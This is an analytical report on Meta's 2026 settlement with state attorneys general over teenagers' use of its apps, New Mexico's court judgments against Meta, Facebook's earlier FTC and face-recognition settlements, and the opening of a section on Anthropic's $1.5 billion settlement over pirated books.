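The sum sought at trial is closer to a maximum than a forecast, though, because the states multiply a penalty by a very large number of alleged violations, and a court can reduce either number. It is more useful to ask how likely a loss had to be for the settlement to make financial sense for Meta. If the only possible outcomes were paying $200 billion or nothing, a 5% chance of losing would have cost Meta $10 billion on average, about the same as the guaranteed payment in today's money. But that payment also ended the claims of 47 other attorneys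 general, so Meta could have had good reason to sign even if it put its chance of losing the first trial well below 5%. However, Meta also accepted the limits on teenagers' use, and the more those cost, the greater the risk it must have seen.

### How the contingent payment works

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, named three rivals when describing the condition: TikTok, YouTube and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Meta's announcement and Calvert's analysis mention only TikTok and YouTube, possibly because Snap would have to accept the limits but not match Meta's contingent payment. Only rivals with profits above $10 billion have to match it, and Snap's profits are below that.

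Under the agreement, a rival counts toward "industry-wide adoption" if it adopts a daily time limit, a block on night-time use and age checks, whether by settlement, under a statute or voluntarily with an audit. According to Meta, the daily limit is one hour. That is stricter in one respect than Meta's own current rule, which lets a teenager spend the whole two-hour allowance on Instagram.

According to Meta, its larger rivals, YouTube and TikTok, must then each pay an amount equal to the whole contingent part, about $5.3 billion by its figures. Half of Meta's withheld money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If both companies adopted the limits but only YouTube paid, Meta would apparently owe about $2.65 billion. Because payment is a separate condition, a law forcing both companies to adopt the limits would not by itself release the money.

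Once its rivals have met the condition, Meta must also tighten its limits. The daily limit becomes one hour per app, and the night block grows from six hours to nine, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The longer night block affects every teenager who uses the apps late, but the new daily limit affects only those who spend more than an hour a day on one app. A teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram and none on Facebook loses an hour, while one who spends an hour on each loses nothing.

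In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta says it wants the condition because teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. If so, limits on Meta alone do less for teenagers' sleep than the agreement's text suggests, and they also send Meta's advertising audience to its competitors. Nall also links the condition to Meta's defense in court. Meta has long argued that nobody can prove its apps caused a given teenager's problems, because teenagers use several platforms, so it makes sense for Meta to insist that the other platforms share the remedy.

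If a rival such as YouTube joins, Meta's contingent payment goes to the states, so the clause can influence rivals only indirectly, by giving the attorneys general a stronger reason to pursue them. Keller calls the money a "bounty" that a corporation pays state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors, and she has found no precedent for it. The 1998 tobacco settlement protected companies that signed by lowering their payments when they lost customers to companies that had not, whereas Meta withholds money until its rivals sign.

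The states already had a reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube, since each might pay $5.3 billion, or $10.6 billion in total. Meta's $5 billion raises the reward by almost half, but it has a larger effect on which deals are worth accepting. Suppose TikTok offered the states $4 billion and a ban on infinite scroll, with no daily limit. An attorney general might think this better for teenagers than Meta's terms, but it would not meet Meta's condition, so accepting it could cost the states money from Meta.

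The parity clause extends any stricter limits that one state wins to the others, so a state that settles early doesn't end up with weaker terms than a neighbor that held out. But the clause also gives Meta a reason to refuse later concessions. Meta might have accepted a one-hour limit to end a lawsuit in a single small state, but under the clause that limit would soon apply almost everywhere. This makes stricter limits less likely. TikTok's deal with Alabama, a month later, also links one state's terms to what the others do, but more crudely, through money.

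### What the rivals have done

Attorney General Tong immediately told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, "You're next." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the problem industry-wide and said the states would not be satisfied until they had addressed all of it, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, refused to join the settlement, saying the company already had safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube CEO rejects joining Meta child safety settlement* (2026). He told CNN in late September that YouTube had invested heavily in safety measures for young users and would continue to do so, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*.

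Calvert thinks the clause may still tempt Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok, because they could pay about $5.3 billion now to avoid lawsuits later. He mentions the millions they would probably spend on lawyers, but the possible penalties matter far more at that price. A company facing a claim of $200 billion would expect to save money by paying $5.3 billion if it put its chance of losing above about 2.7%. This calculation leaves out the advertising revenue it would lose under a one-hour limit, which could be considerable for YouTube. It also leaves out what YouTube gains by waiting, since some of the teenagers who reach Meta's limit will presumably open YouTube.

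TikTok reached a separate settlement with one state, Alabama. The state had sued it in 2025 over the app's effects on young people's mental well-being, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. They reached the deal on September 25, shortly before a trial. TikTok agreed to add safety features for teenagers and pay at least $100 million, according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026).

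According to Keller, TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. TikTok has therefore guaranteed only 39% of the $300 million total, compared with about 71% of Meta's $17.1 billion. Both companies hold back money until others sign, but Meta's condition puts pressure on its competitors, while TikTok's gives Alabama a reason to persuade other states to settle.

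TikTok's terms resemble Meta's and sometimes use identical language, but Keller considers the product commitments rather weak by comparison, so it is doubtful that they would count as comparable under Meta's agreement, even if every state accepted them. TikTok's payments are not obviously low. Alabama has a little over five million residents, so TikTok would pay about $22 per resident up front and $58 in full. At the full rate, settling with the whole country would cost TikTok about $20 billion, nearly four times the matching payment. However, Alabama had a trial date and was the first to sign, so later states may have to accept less.

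On November 11, Keller compared Meta's agreement with only one rival deal, Alabama's. YouTube was refusing and TikTok was offering weaker terms, so Meta was not yet close to owing the contingent payment.

### National baseline or regulatory capture

People who welcome the clause see it as a way to get national rules without Congress. The states cannot bind the whole industry in one lawsuit, but they can write one set of terms and press each company to accept it. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, describe the deal as a blueprint for similar restrictions on the other platforms. They add that it could also benefit Meta by pushing rivals into the same regime while leaving Meta's recommendation business largely intact.

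Critics put that second point more strongly. Calvert cites the charge that the settlement amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Regulatory capture normally means that a company comes to control the agency that regulates it. Here the charge is that Meta, as a defendant, helped to write rules for its competitors and is paying the enforcers to spread them. Platformer objects that Congress, not a "social media cartel", should decide on late-night notifications to teenagers. It compares Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A platform that is alone in limiting teenagers' use loses them to the others, but no platform gains an advantage if all of them impose limits.

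The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma supports the states as much as the critics. If it is accurate, platforms will not adopt strict limits individually, and the standard solution is a common rule. The same terms can protect both teenagers and Meta's market share, so the benefit to Meta doesn't show that the rule is bad.

If the clause works, Meta owes another $5 billion and must shorten the hours of use it allows. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have preferred a version that cost it nothing. But $5 billion over several years may be a modest price for applying a one-hour limit to TikTok and YouTube, and Meta could choose which obligations counted. The three that trigger the payment concern time and age, and leave out changes to the recommendation algorithms that all these companies depend on. That omission is the best evidence for the capture reading, although the 2024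 ruling on Section 230 had already made such changes hard for the states to win.

TikTok's deal raises a different doubt about the baseline. If each company negotiates its own version and offers a state extra money for bringing in other companies, the terms may shift toward whatever the next defendant will accept, whereas a statute would apply the same terms to all of them.

The settlement also faces a constitutional objection. The legal publication Lawfare describes it as "jawboning", in which officials press a middleman to restrict speech that the First Amendment would not let them restrict directly. The charge is debatable for Meta, since the states had a pending case about its own conduct, parts of which had survived a motion to dismiss, and Meta chose to settle during the trial. It is more serious for Meta's rivals, because an attorney general who tells YouTube that it is next now stands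 to collect money from Meta if YouTube gives in. YouTube can still make the state prove its case before a judge, and Mohan's refusal suggests that it is willing to. Users, including children, are in a weaker position because, as Keller points out, they have no meaningful opportunity to challenge the terms, even where a law imposing the same limits would be unconstitutional.

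## New Mexico: what a court ordered when Meta did not settle

New Mexico took two lawsuits against Meta to judgment in 2026, one over children's safety and one over the privacy of Facebook users. The child-safety case involves many of the same issues as the multistate settlement. The judge issued his final order in that case on August 6, about three weeks before Meta signed the settlement, so the order shows fairly directly what a court would impose for conduct over which other states settled.

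### The undercover accounts and the jury

New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in December 2023. His team had posed as children on social media and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response, according to Fortune (2026). Like the other states, New Mexico aimed its complaint at Meta's own conduct to avoid Section 230, its Department of Justice explained in a briefing.

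New Mexico's First Judicial District Court split the trial into two phases. In the first, from February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's deceptive-practices law. Jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The count equals about 38% of Instagram's roughly 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*.

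### What the judge ordered

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase in May without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory and argued that a court may make the owner stop the pollution, but not close the factory or change what it produces. The judge accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. In his view, the pollution was psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children, and it spread from the apps to schools, hospitals and the police.

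Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish such an effect, but the judge found their approach too restrictive. Ward's estimate covers all social media, and teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps. The judge held Meta responsible as a substantial contributor and reduced its payment to reflect its market share.

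The state asked for $3.7 billion at the start of the second phase (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). By June it was asking for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). The judge ordered $567 million, including $420 million for treatment and $33 million for awareness and prevention. The order covers five years of work instead of the 15 that the state's expert proposed, because a nuisance order can address existing harm and highly probable risks but not whatever may arise over 15 years. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million.

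He also imposed conduct terms for five years, many of them concerning sexual exploitation. Meta may not recommend a teenager's account to an adult who has no connection to it, and must disable all of an adult's accounts after a single offense of exploiting a child. A person must review reports of exploitation within 48 hours. Someone at Meta must also check reports of new abuse images before they go to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. A police commander had testified that officers needed a warrant to view the material in about 75% of Meta's reports, because nobody at Meta had reviewed it.

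Teenagers may spend at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, the limit the state had proposed, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). This averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month.

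### What he refused to order

The judge found that infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations contribute to compulsive use, but he did not order Meta to change them. These features determine how people see other users' posts, so he thought ordering changes could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He was also concerned that banning features the whole industry uses only at Meta could damage the company's ability to compete. He found the state's requests on algorithms too vague to measure as well.

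He was willing to regulate notifications and like counts because they have less to do with content. In 2024, by contrast, the federal judge in Oakland blocked the states' unfair-design claims over both.

Either side could challenge the judge's use of Section 230. He ruled that it did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the claim was about design and not about what users post. But in deciding the remedy, he declined to order changes to some of the same design features because he considered them too close to publishing. On appeal, Meta could argue that it should not be liable for a feature that a court cannot order it to remove.

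The judge also concluded that another federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, prevented him from ordering Meta to ask children for personal data or track them, even to find out their age. He therefore adopted Meta's own proposals for age checks, including that it try to build, within two years, a model that detects children under 13. He called the proposals "far from ideal or sufficient". On the problem as a whole, he wrote that "the regulatory solutions to these problems lie in the executive and legislative branches".

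The judge refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not specified what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must file a public report with the court twice a year.

### The ban on romantic chatbots

The order prohibits Meta from letting New Mexico users under 18 have romantic or sexualized interactions with its AI chatbots. Adults in the state may not use the chatbots to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Judge Biedscheid imposed the ban as part of the remedy for the nuisance. It was not part of the jury's verdict, and it does not rest on a statute about chatbots.

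The judge's reasoning was brief. An expert on online child exploitation had testified that adults and teenagers could misuse the chatbots for sexualized conversations. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, so the judge thought it should have expected them to misuse the chatbots too. He did not discuss the First Amendment on this point or define "romantic", which leaves Meta room to dispute the term. Section 230 may be less of an obstacle, since a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own system and not from another user.

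Torrez considers the multistate deal weaker than the court's order. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he had hoped the deal would include the chatbot ban and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages, though he still called it "real progress". The settlement does omit the chatbot ban. The difference on messages is smaller, because both stop adults from messaging teenagers they aren't connected with. The settlement goes further than the court did on several other subjects.

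| Subject | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night block | None | Midnight to 6 a.m., except messaging |
| Notifications | Off at night and during school | Off during the same hours |
| Autoplay and personalized feed | No change | Teenagers can turn them off |
| Cosmetic filters | No ban | Ban |
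| Age checks | Better detection, no maximum error rate | A check on every user, with maximum error rates |
| Romantic chatbots for minors | Ban | No specific rule |
| Oversight | Public reports by Meta | Independent auditor, confidential reports |

### The appeal and the second judgment

Meta said in August that it would appeal, and no appeals court has ruled yet. It can ask to delay payment until the court hears its appeal, but it would owe interest if it lost (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year term also stops running during the appeal, which suggests that the conduct terms would be delayed too. New Mexico's teenagers could therefore get their protections later than teenagers in the states that settled.

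The second judgment came in the lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, which Meta had once said a settlement with Facebook users would end. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of Meta's statements about privacy and other policies were misleading. It multiplied them by their potential audience in the state and counted more than 43 million violations, compared with 75,000 under the same law in the child-safety case. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew calculated the law would justify a penalty of over $219 billion and, on October 21, ordered $25 billion. Interest runs at 15% a year, according to Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026), so a year's delay would add $3.75 billion if the full penalty were upheld.

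The $25 billion figure may well not survive. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Jones that its most vulnerable point is that it counts violations without proof that a particular person saw the statement or relied on it. The $375 million penalty is less open to this objection because that jury had to count teenagers whose use of the platform depended on what they knew. Meta could also argue that $25 billion violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

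### The award per resident

The $942 million comes to about $449 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents, as of 2020. The settlement's guaranteed payment of $12.1 billion comes to about $43 for each of the roughly 284 million people in the states that settled and the District of Columbia, and slightly less if the three territories are included. The full $17.1 billion would come to about $60 each. The 284 million figure is the US population of about 340 million minus Texas (31 million), Florida (23 million) and New Mexico.

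New Mexico's award is about ten times the guaranteed payment per resident, but an appeals court can still reduce or reverse it. On money alone, an attorney general who expected an award like New Mexico's should have settled for $43 only if the chance of winning it and keeping it on appeal was below about 10%. A settlement also brings conduct terms sooner, and a small state acting alone has less leverage over those terms. In April, according to Gioino, Meta threatened to pull its apps from New Mexico entirely, something it could hardly have done in 47 states at once.

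The gap is far wider in the privacy case, where $25 billion comes to about $11,900 per resident. Meta told the judge that the penalty should be at most $3.45 billion. Even that is more than seven times the $459 million that most of the other attorneys general together accepted to settle their Cambridge Analytica claims. New Mexico's case, however, also covered statements about hate speech and misinformation.

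### Florida's refusal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join the multistate deal and called the sum "weak", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*.

On October 7, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to make Meta check users' ages and curb addictive features. He argued that the settlement proves Meta can do so, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. The settlement creates no precedent, but it can be evidence of what is feasible. It also weakens Judge Biedscheid's concern about competition, at least for limits that Meta already has to apply in most of the country. It does not help Florida with infinite scroll, which Meta kept, and it does not override any limits that Section 230 or the First Amendment places on what a court can order.

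### Fiss's case against settlement

Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that courts interpret and apply the law for the public as well as ending disputes between two parties, and that a settlement deprives the public of a ruling. A judge who later has to enforce or modify the agreement has no findings to work from.

The New Mexico case supports his point about public findings. Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms substantially contribute to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He also found that Meta's published reports on how often content breaks its rules do not adequately disclose the risks to young users. In the federal case, the states had made a similar charge about Meta's bullying figures, which the settlement left undecided. The ruling also quotes internal documents, including a 2019 finding that 26% of the accounts Instagram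 recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

The case for precedent is weaker so far, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts unless an appeals court upholds it. The appeal puts the money at risk, but it is also the way to get the precedent Fiss wanted. It could instead produce a precedent that favors Meta, which can already cite the judge's reasons for leaving its algorithms alone.

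Defenders of settlement can reply that Meta agreed to limits that a court may have had no power to impose. This reply is weakest on time limits, because Judge Biedscheid did impose one, though his is looser than the one Meta agreed to and could be overturned on appeal. It is stronger on autoplay and personalized feeds, where he refused to order any change. It is strongest on age checks, which he believed federal law prevented him from ordering, whereas the settling states could make them easier by giving up some of their own privacy claims. The contingent payment is also meant to address his concern about burdening only Meta.

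However, Meta had already offered in court some of what it conceded in the settlement. The notification hours in the multistate deal match those in the New Mexico order, and Judge Biedscheid had based that part of his order on Meta's proposals.

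## What earlier payments changed at Facebook

It is too early to tell whether the multistate settlement or the New Mexico cases will change Meta's behavior, because the settlement is only a few months old and the New Mexico cases are going to appeal. But the company had already settled several privacy cases as Facebook, its name until 2021, and those agreements have had years to take effect. There is a record of what happened after each one, though nobody can observe what Facebook would have done without it. Facebook may also be unusual, since few companies have as much money or depend so heavily on personal data.

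### The 2012 order

In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. The settlement order became final in August 2012. According to the FTC, it required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond what their privacy settings allowed, run a comprehensive privacy program, and hire an independent auditor to examine the program every two years. *US finalizes privacy settlement with Facebook* (Jesdanun, 2012) reported that the audits were to continue for 20 years.

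Facebook paid no fine in its 2012 settlement with the FTC. Carr (2012), in *FTC Confirms Facebook Privacy Settlement, Sans Fines*, contrasted this with the $22.5 million that the FTC had just obtained from Google. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one that breaks an existing FTC order, as it said Google had. The settlement put Facebook under such an order, which made future deception more expensive, provided that the FTC enforced the order. According to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, the FTC charged no violation between 2012 and 2018 despite numerous complaints.

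One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement. According to eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved*, he worried that it might not "unequivocally cover" all of Facebook, particularly the apps that other companies ran on it. The next scandal began with one of those apps.

### Cambridge Analytica

When someone installed an app on Facebook, the app could also collect data about that person's friends, who had never agreed to it. A researcher used such an app to gather data on as many as 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, obtained the data from him and used it to profile voters for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico after jury finds company* (2026).

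The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had hidden this kind of sharing from its users while the 2012 order was in force. Users who chose the most restrictive sharing settings could still have their data passed to friends' apps unless they found a separate page of app settings and opted out there. Facebook had added a warning about this to its main privacy page in May 2012, then removed it four months after the order became final. In April 2014 it announced it would stop letting apps collect friends' data, but it told developers of existing apps they could continue for another year.

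The audits did not stop any of this. PwC, the accounting firm that carried them out, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after news reports about Cambridge Analytica.

### The 2019 order

The FTC announced a second settlement with Facebook on July 24, 2019. This time Facebook was already under an order, so the agency could demand a penalty. It obtained $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data-security penalty anywhere in the world.

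Most of the new conduct terms, which also run for 20 years, concern how Facebook makes privacy decisions. A committee of independent directors oversees those decisions, and only the committee can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy program. Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the program complies with the order, and a false certification exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties. Staff must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. An outside assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say, which addresses a weakness of the earlier audits.

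The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) argued that Facebook's violations resulted directly from its advertising business, which earns money by tracking what users do. The settlement left that business alone. According to JD Supra's summary, Chopra also objected that it gave executives blanket immunity and let Facebook decide for itself how much privacy was appropriate. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook to court. She warned that the order would not restrict how the company collects or uses people's data, according to MIT Technology Review. That is largely right, though the order does ban a few practices, such as targeting ads with phone numbers that people gave for security.

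Both dissenters also thought $5 billion was too little, according to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses*. The three commissioners in the majority replied that a court would probably have awarded far less, after years of litigation. Facebook made $22.1 billion in profit in 2018, so the penalty equaled more than 80 days of profit. The guaranteed payment in 2026 equals only about 55 days of Meta's profit. If the 2019 penalty was too small to change Facebook's behavior, the larger headline figure in 2026 gives little reason to expect that the new settlement will.

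The dissenters' criticism of the conduct terms is harder to answer, because a company can hold every required meeting and file every certificate while still collecting as much data as before. The 2026 settlement is more specific, since it sets hours of use and maximum error rates that an auditor can check.

### The FTC's 2023 accusation

A federal court in Washington approved the settlement in April 2020. The FTC then added the new terms to its own 2012 order, according to its case record, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025). This put the same obligations in both a court order and an agency order, and the FTC and Facebook have since argued over which one governs.

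On May 3, 2023, the FTC accused Meta of breaking the 2020 order and proposed a stricter one. The new order would ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18 and set new limits on facial recognition, according to Next TV's *FTC Proposes Banning Facebook from Monetizing Youth Data*. The agency relied partly on the outside assessor, who had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy program, according to IAPP. The 2019 settlement worked better than its predecessor in that the new assessor reported problems and the FTC acted on them.

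The agency also made two more specific accusations, according to Fox Business' *Meta faces blanket FTC ban over use of minors' data for targeted*. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a user had not opened for 90 days, but some developers continued to receive data. And in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, some children could talk in groups with people their parents had not approved. These problems are weaker evidence of the 2019 settlement's effect, because both began before the 2020 order took effect. Facebook fixed the Messenger Kids fault in 2019 and disclosed the developers' access in mid-2020.

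Meta called the FTC's move a political stunt and said it had put vast resources into an industry-leading privacy program. By early 2025, it said the program had cost more than $8 billion since 2019. If that is accurate, complying with the conduct terms has cost more than the penalty, although Meta would presumably have spent some of the money anyway. At the FTC's hearing, Meta's lawyer said the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations (FTC transcript, 2024).

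Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to open the case but questioned whether the alleged violations had enough to do with the proposed ban on using minors' data. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson asked why the FTC proposed to rewrite its own order when it could have asked the federal court to punish Meta for contempt, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

The case has moved slowly. After several extensions, Meta filed its full response in April 2024. In January 2025 the commissioners decided that they had the power to modify the order. Ferguson, who was about to become chair, agreed that the power exists, but sanctions could still be years away, according to Swift (2025) in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing in federal court that only the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's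 *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

Three and a half years after the accusation, nobody has ruled on whether Meta broke the order. A company with good lawyers can delay enforcement of a court order for years, even though an order is supposed to be easier to enforce than a contract. The states in the 2026 settlement should at least avoid this particular argument, because they would take a violation to the courts that entered their judgments.

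### Two payments for face recognition

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned users' photos, turned each face into a numerical template and suggested the person's name. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to obtain written consent before they collect such data. It lets individuals sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Illinois users brought a class action in 2015.

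The class had about 6.9 million members, so even at $1,000 each, Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $550 million. Judge James Donato doubted that this was enough, and the parties raised it to $650 million, or about $94 per class member. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition for class members and delete their templates unless they consented.

Texas has a similar law, under which its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued in February 2022, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years.

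| Date | Lawsuits and payments | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | FTC announces its $5 billion settlement | Facebook must get consent for uses beyond those it has disclosed |
| September 2019 | Illinois case still pending | Facebook turns the feature off by default for new users |
| February 2021 | Judge approves the $650 million Illinois settlement | Facebook must delete Illinois templates unless users consent |
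| November 2021 | Texas has not yet sued | Facebook announces the end of the feature everywhere |
| July 2024 | Meta settles with Texas for $1.4 billion | Feature already gone for over two years |
| October 2024 | Both states have settled | Meta begins testing face recognition against scams |

Facebook shut down the feature before the Texas payment. The Illinois case may have contributed to that decision, though Facebook attributed it to public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules. It deleted the templates of more than a billion people, although over a third of its daily users had chosen to turn the feature on. The Illinois settlement did not require anything so broad, but Facebook had just paid $650 million over one state and could reasonably expect lawsuits from others.

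Face recognition has since returned in a narrower form. In October 2024 Meta said it would compare faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile photos of celebrities, and use video selfies to help people regain access to locked accounts. It said it would delete the facial data after each comparison. Meta enrolled the celebrities automatically and let them opt out, which would be hard to reconcile with a law that requires consent first. Reuters reported that the trial would leave out Illinois and Texas, along with Britain, the European Union and South Korea.

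The exclusion of those two states is the clearest sign that enforcement changed Meta's later plans. However, the payments may not be the only reason, because both states' statutes remained in force. An executive deciding where to launch the test had to consider those specific laws as well as the $2.05 billion Meta had paid for breaking them. Most of the 2026 settlement's limits on teenagers have no similar statute that would still apply after they expire.

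### Who paid for the penalties

Meta paid the $5 billion FTC penalty with company money, so the cost ultimately fell on its shareholders. Some of them sued in Delaware to make Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders reimburse Meta for more than $8 billion in fines and other costs over its handling of users' privacy, including the FTC penalty.

The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The defendants agreed to pay the company $190 million, or about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought. Directors usually have insurance against such claims, so the defendants may not have paid the full amount themselves.

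The result strengthens Chopra's objection to the immunity for executives. Polinsky and Shavell's model of deterrence treats a company as a single decision-maker that bears its own penalties, but at Facebook the people who made the decisions bore very little of the cost. Zuckerberg's personal certifications should give him a stronger incentive, because he would serve any prison sentence himself, but they cover only compliance with the order.

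### What stopped and what came back

Facebook did stop some of the conduct. By the FTC's account, it continued to share friends' data with some apps until at least June 2018, more than four years after it had promised to stop and a year before it agreed to pay $5 billion. Public outrage and the investigation, which had begun that March, are therefore more likely explanations than the payment itself, though Facebook may have acted because it expected a penalty.

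Facebook continued other practices in a different form. It now uses face recognition to check identities instead of naming people in photographs, and it puts privacy decisions through committees and written reviews. The FTC's case is unresolved, so it is still unclear how much those reviews protect users.

The 2012 order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it protects users' information. Yet the 26 statements that the New Mexico privacy jury found misleading dated from 2010 to 2021, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that some concerned Facebook's investigation of outside apps after Cambridge Analytica. Facebook must therefore have made those statements while the 2012 order was in force. "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their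 data. This was false," the judge wrote, as quoted by Schuettler (2026) in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about*.

The verdict does not prove that the 2019 settlement failed, because many of the statements may predate that settlement and some are not about privacy. The judge has not yet decided whether to add conduct terms to the $25 billion penalty.

Facebook's record suggests that a settlement works better when it covers a specific practice that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether an app suggests names for faces, but establishing whether Facebook had described its privacy settings truthfully took lawsuits and years of investigation. The 2026 settlement contains both kinds of term. The ban on cosmetic filters should be fairly easy to enforce, while the ban on misleading statements about safety closely resembles the promise Facebook made in 2012.

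## Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment for pirated books

Anthropic's $1.5 billion goes to authors and publishers, whereas most of the money in Facebook's privacy settlements went to governments. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, brought the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled on most of the legal questions before the parties settled, so what Anthropic was paying for is clearer than in the Meta case.

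### How Anthropic built its library

Anthropic trains its models on very large amounts of text and came to value well-written books most. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic knew the copies were pirated. It could have bought books, but it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

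Anthropic later became wary of training on the pirated books for legal reasons, though it kept the files. Its models performed worse once it stopped using the books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), and it looked for books of the same quality to buy. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. He then bought millions of print books in bulk, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

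### What Judge Alsup ruled

US law lists four factors for deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training. In his ruling of June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup instead weighed the factors separately for three uses.

| Factor | Training models | Scanning bought books | Keeping a pirated library |
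|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Judge Alsup considered training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a purpose very different from reading them. He compared a model to a person who reads the classics, absorbs their style and then writes something new, without having to pay an author each time they draw on a book they remember. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and this mattered a great deal to the ruling. Anthropic had put software between the model and the user to prevent such copying, and the judge wrote that infringing outputs would make it a different case.

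The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Judge Alsup assumed it would, but compared their argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well. This comparison is probably the most contestable step in the ruling, because a model can produce books much faster than schoolchildren can. Alsup also accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it.

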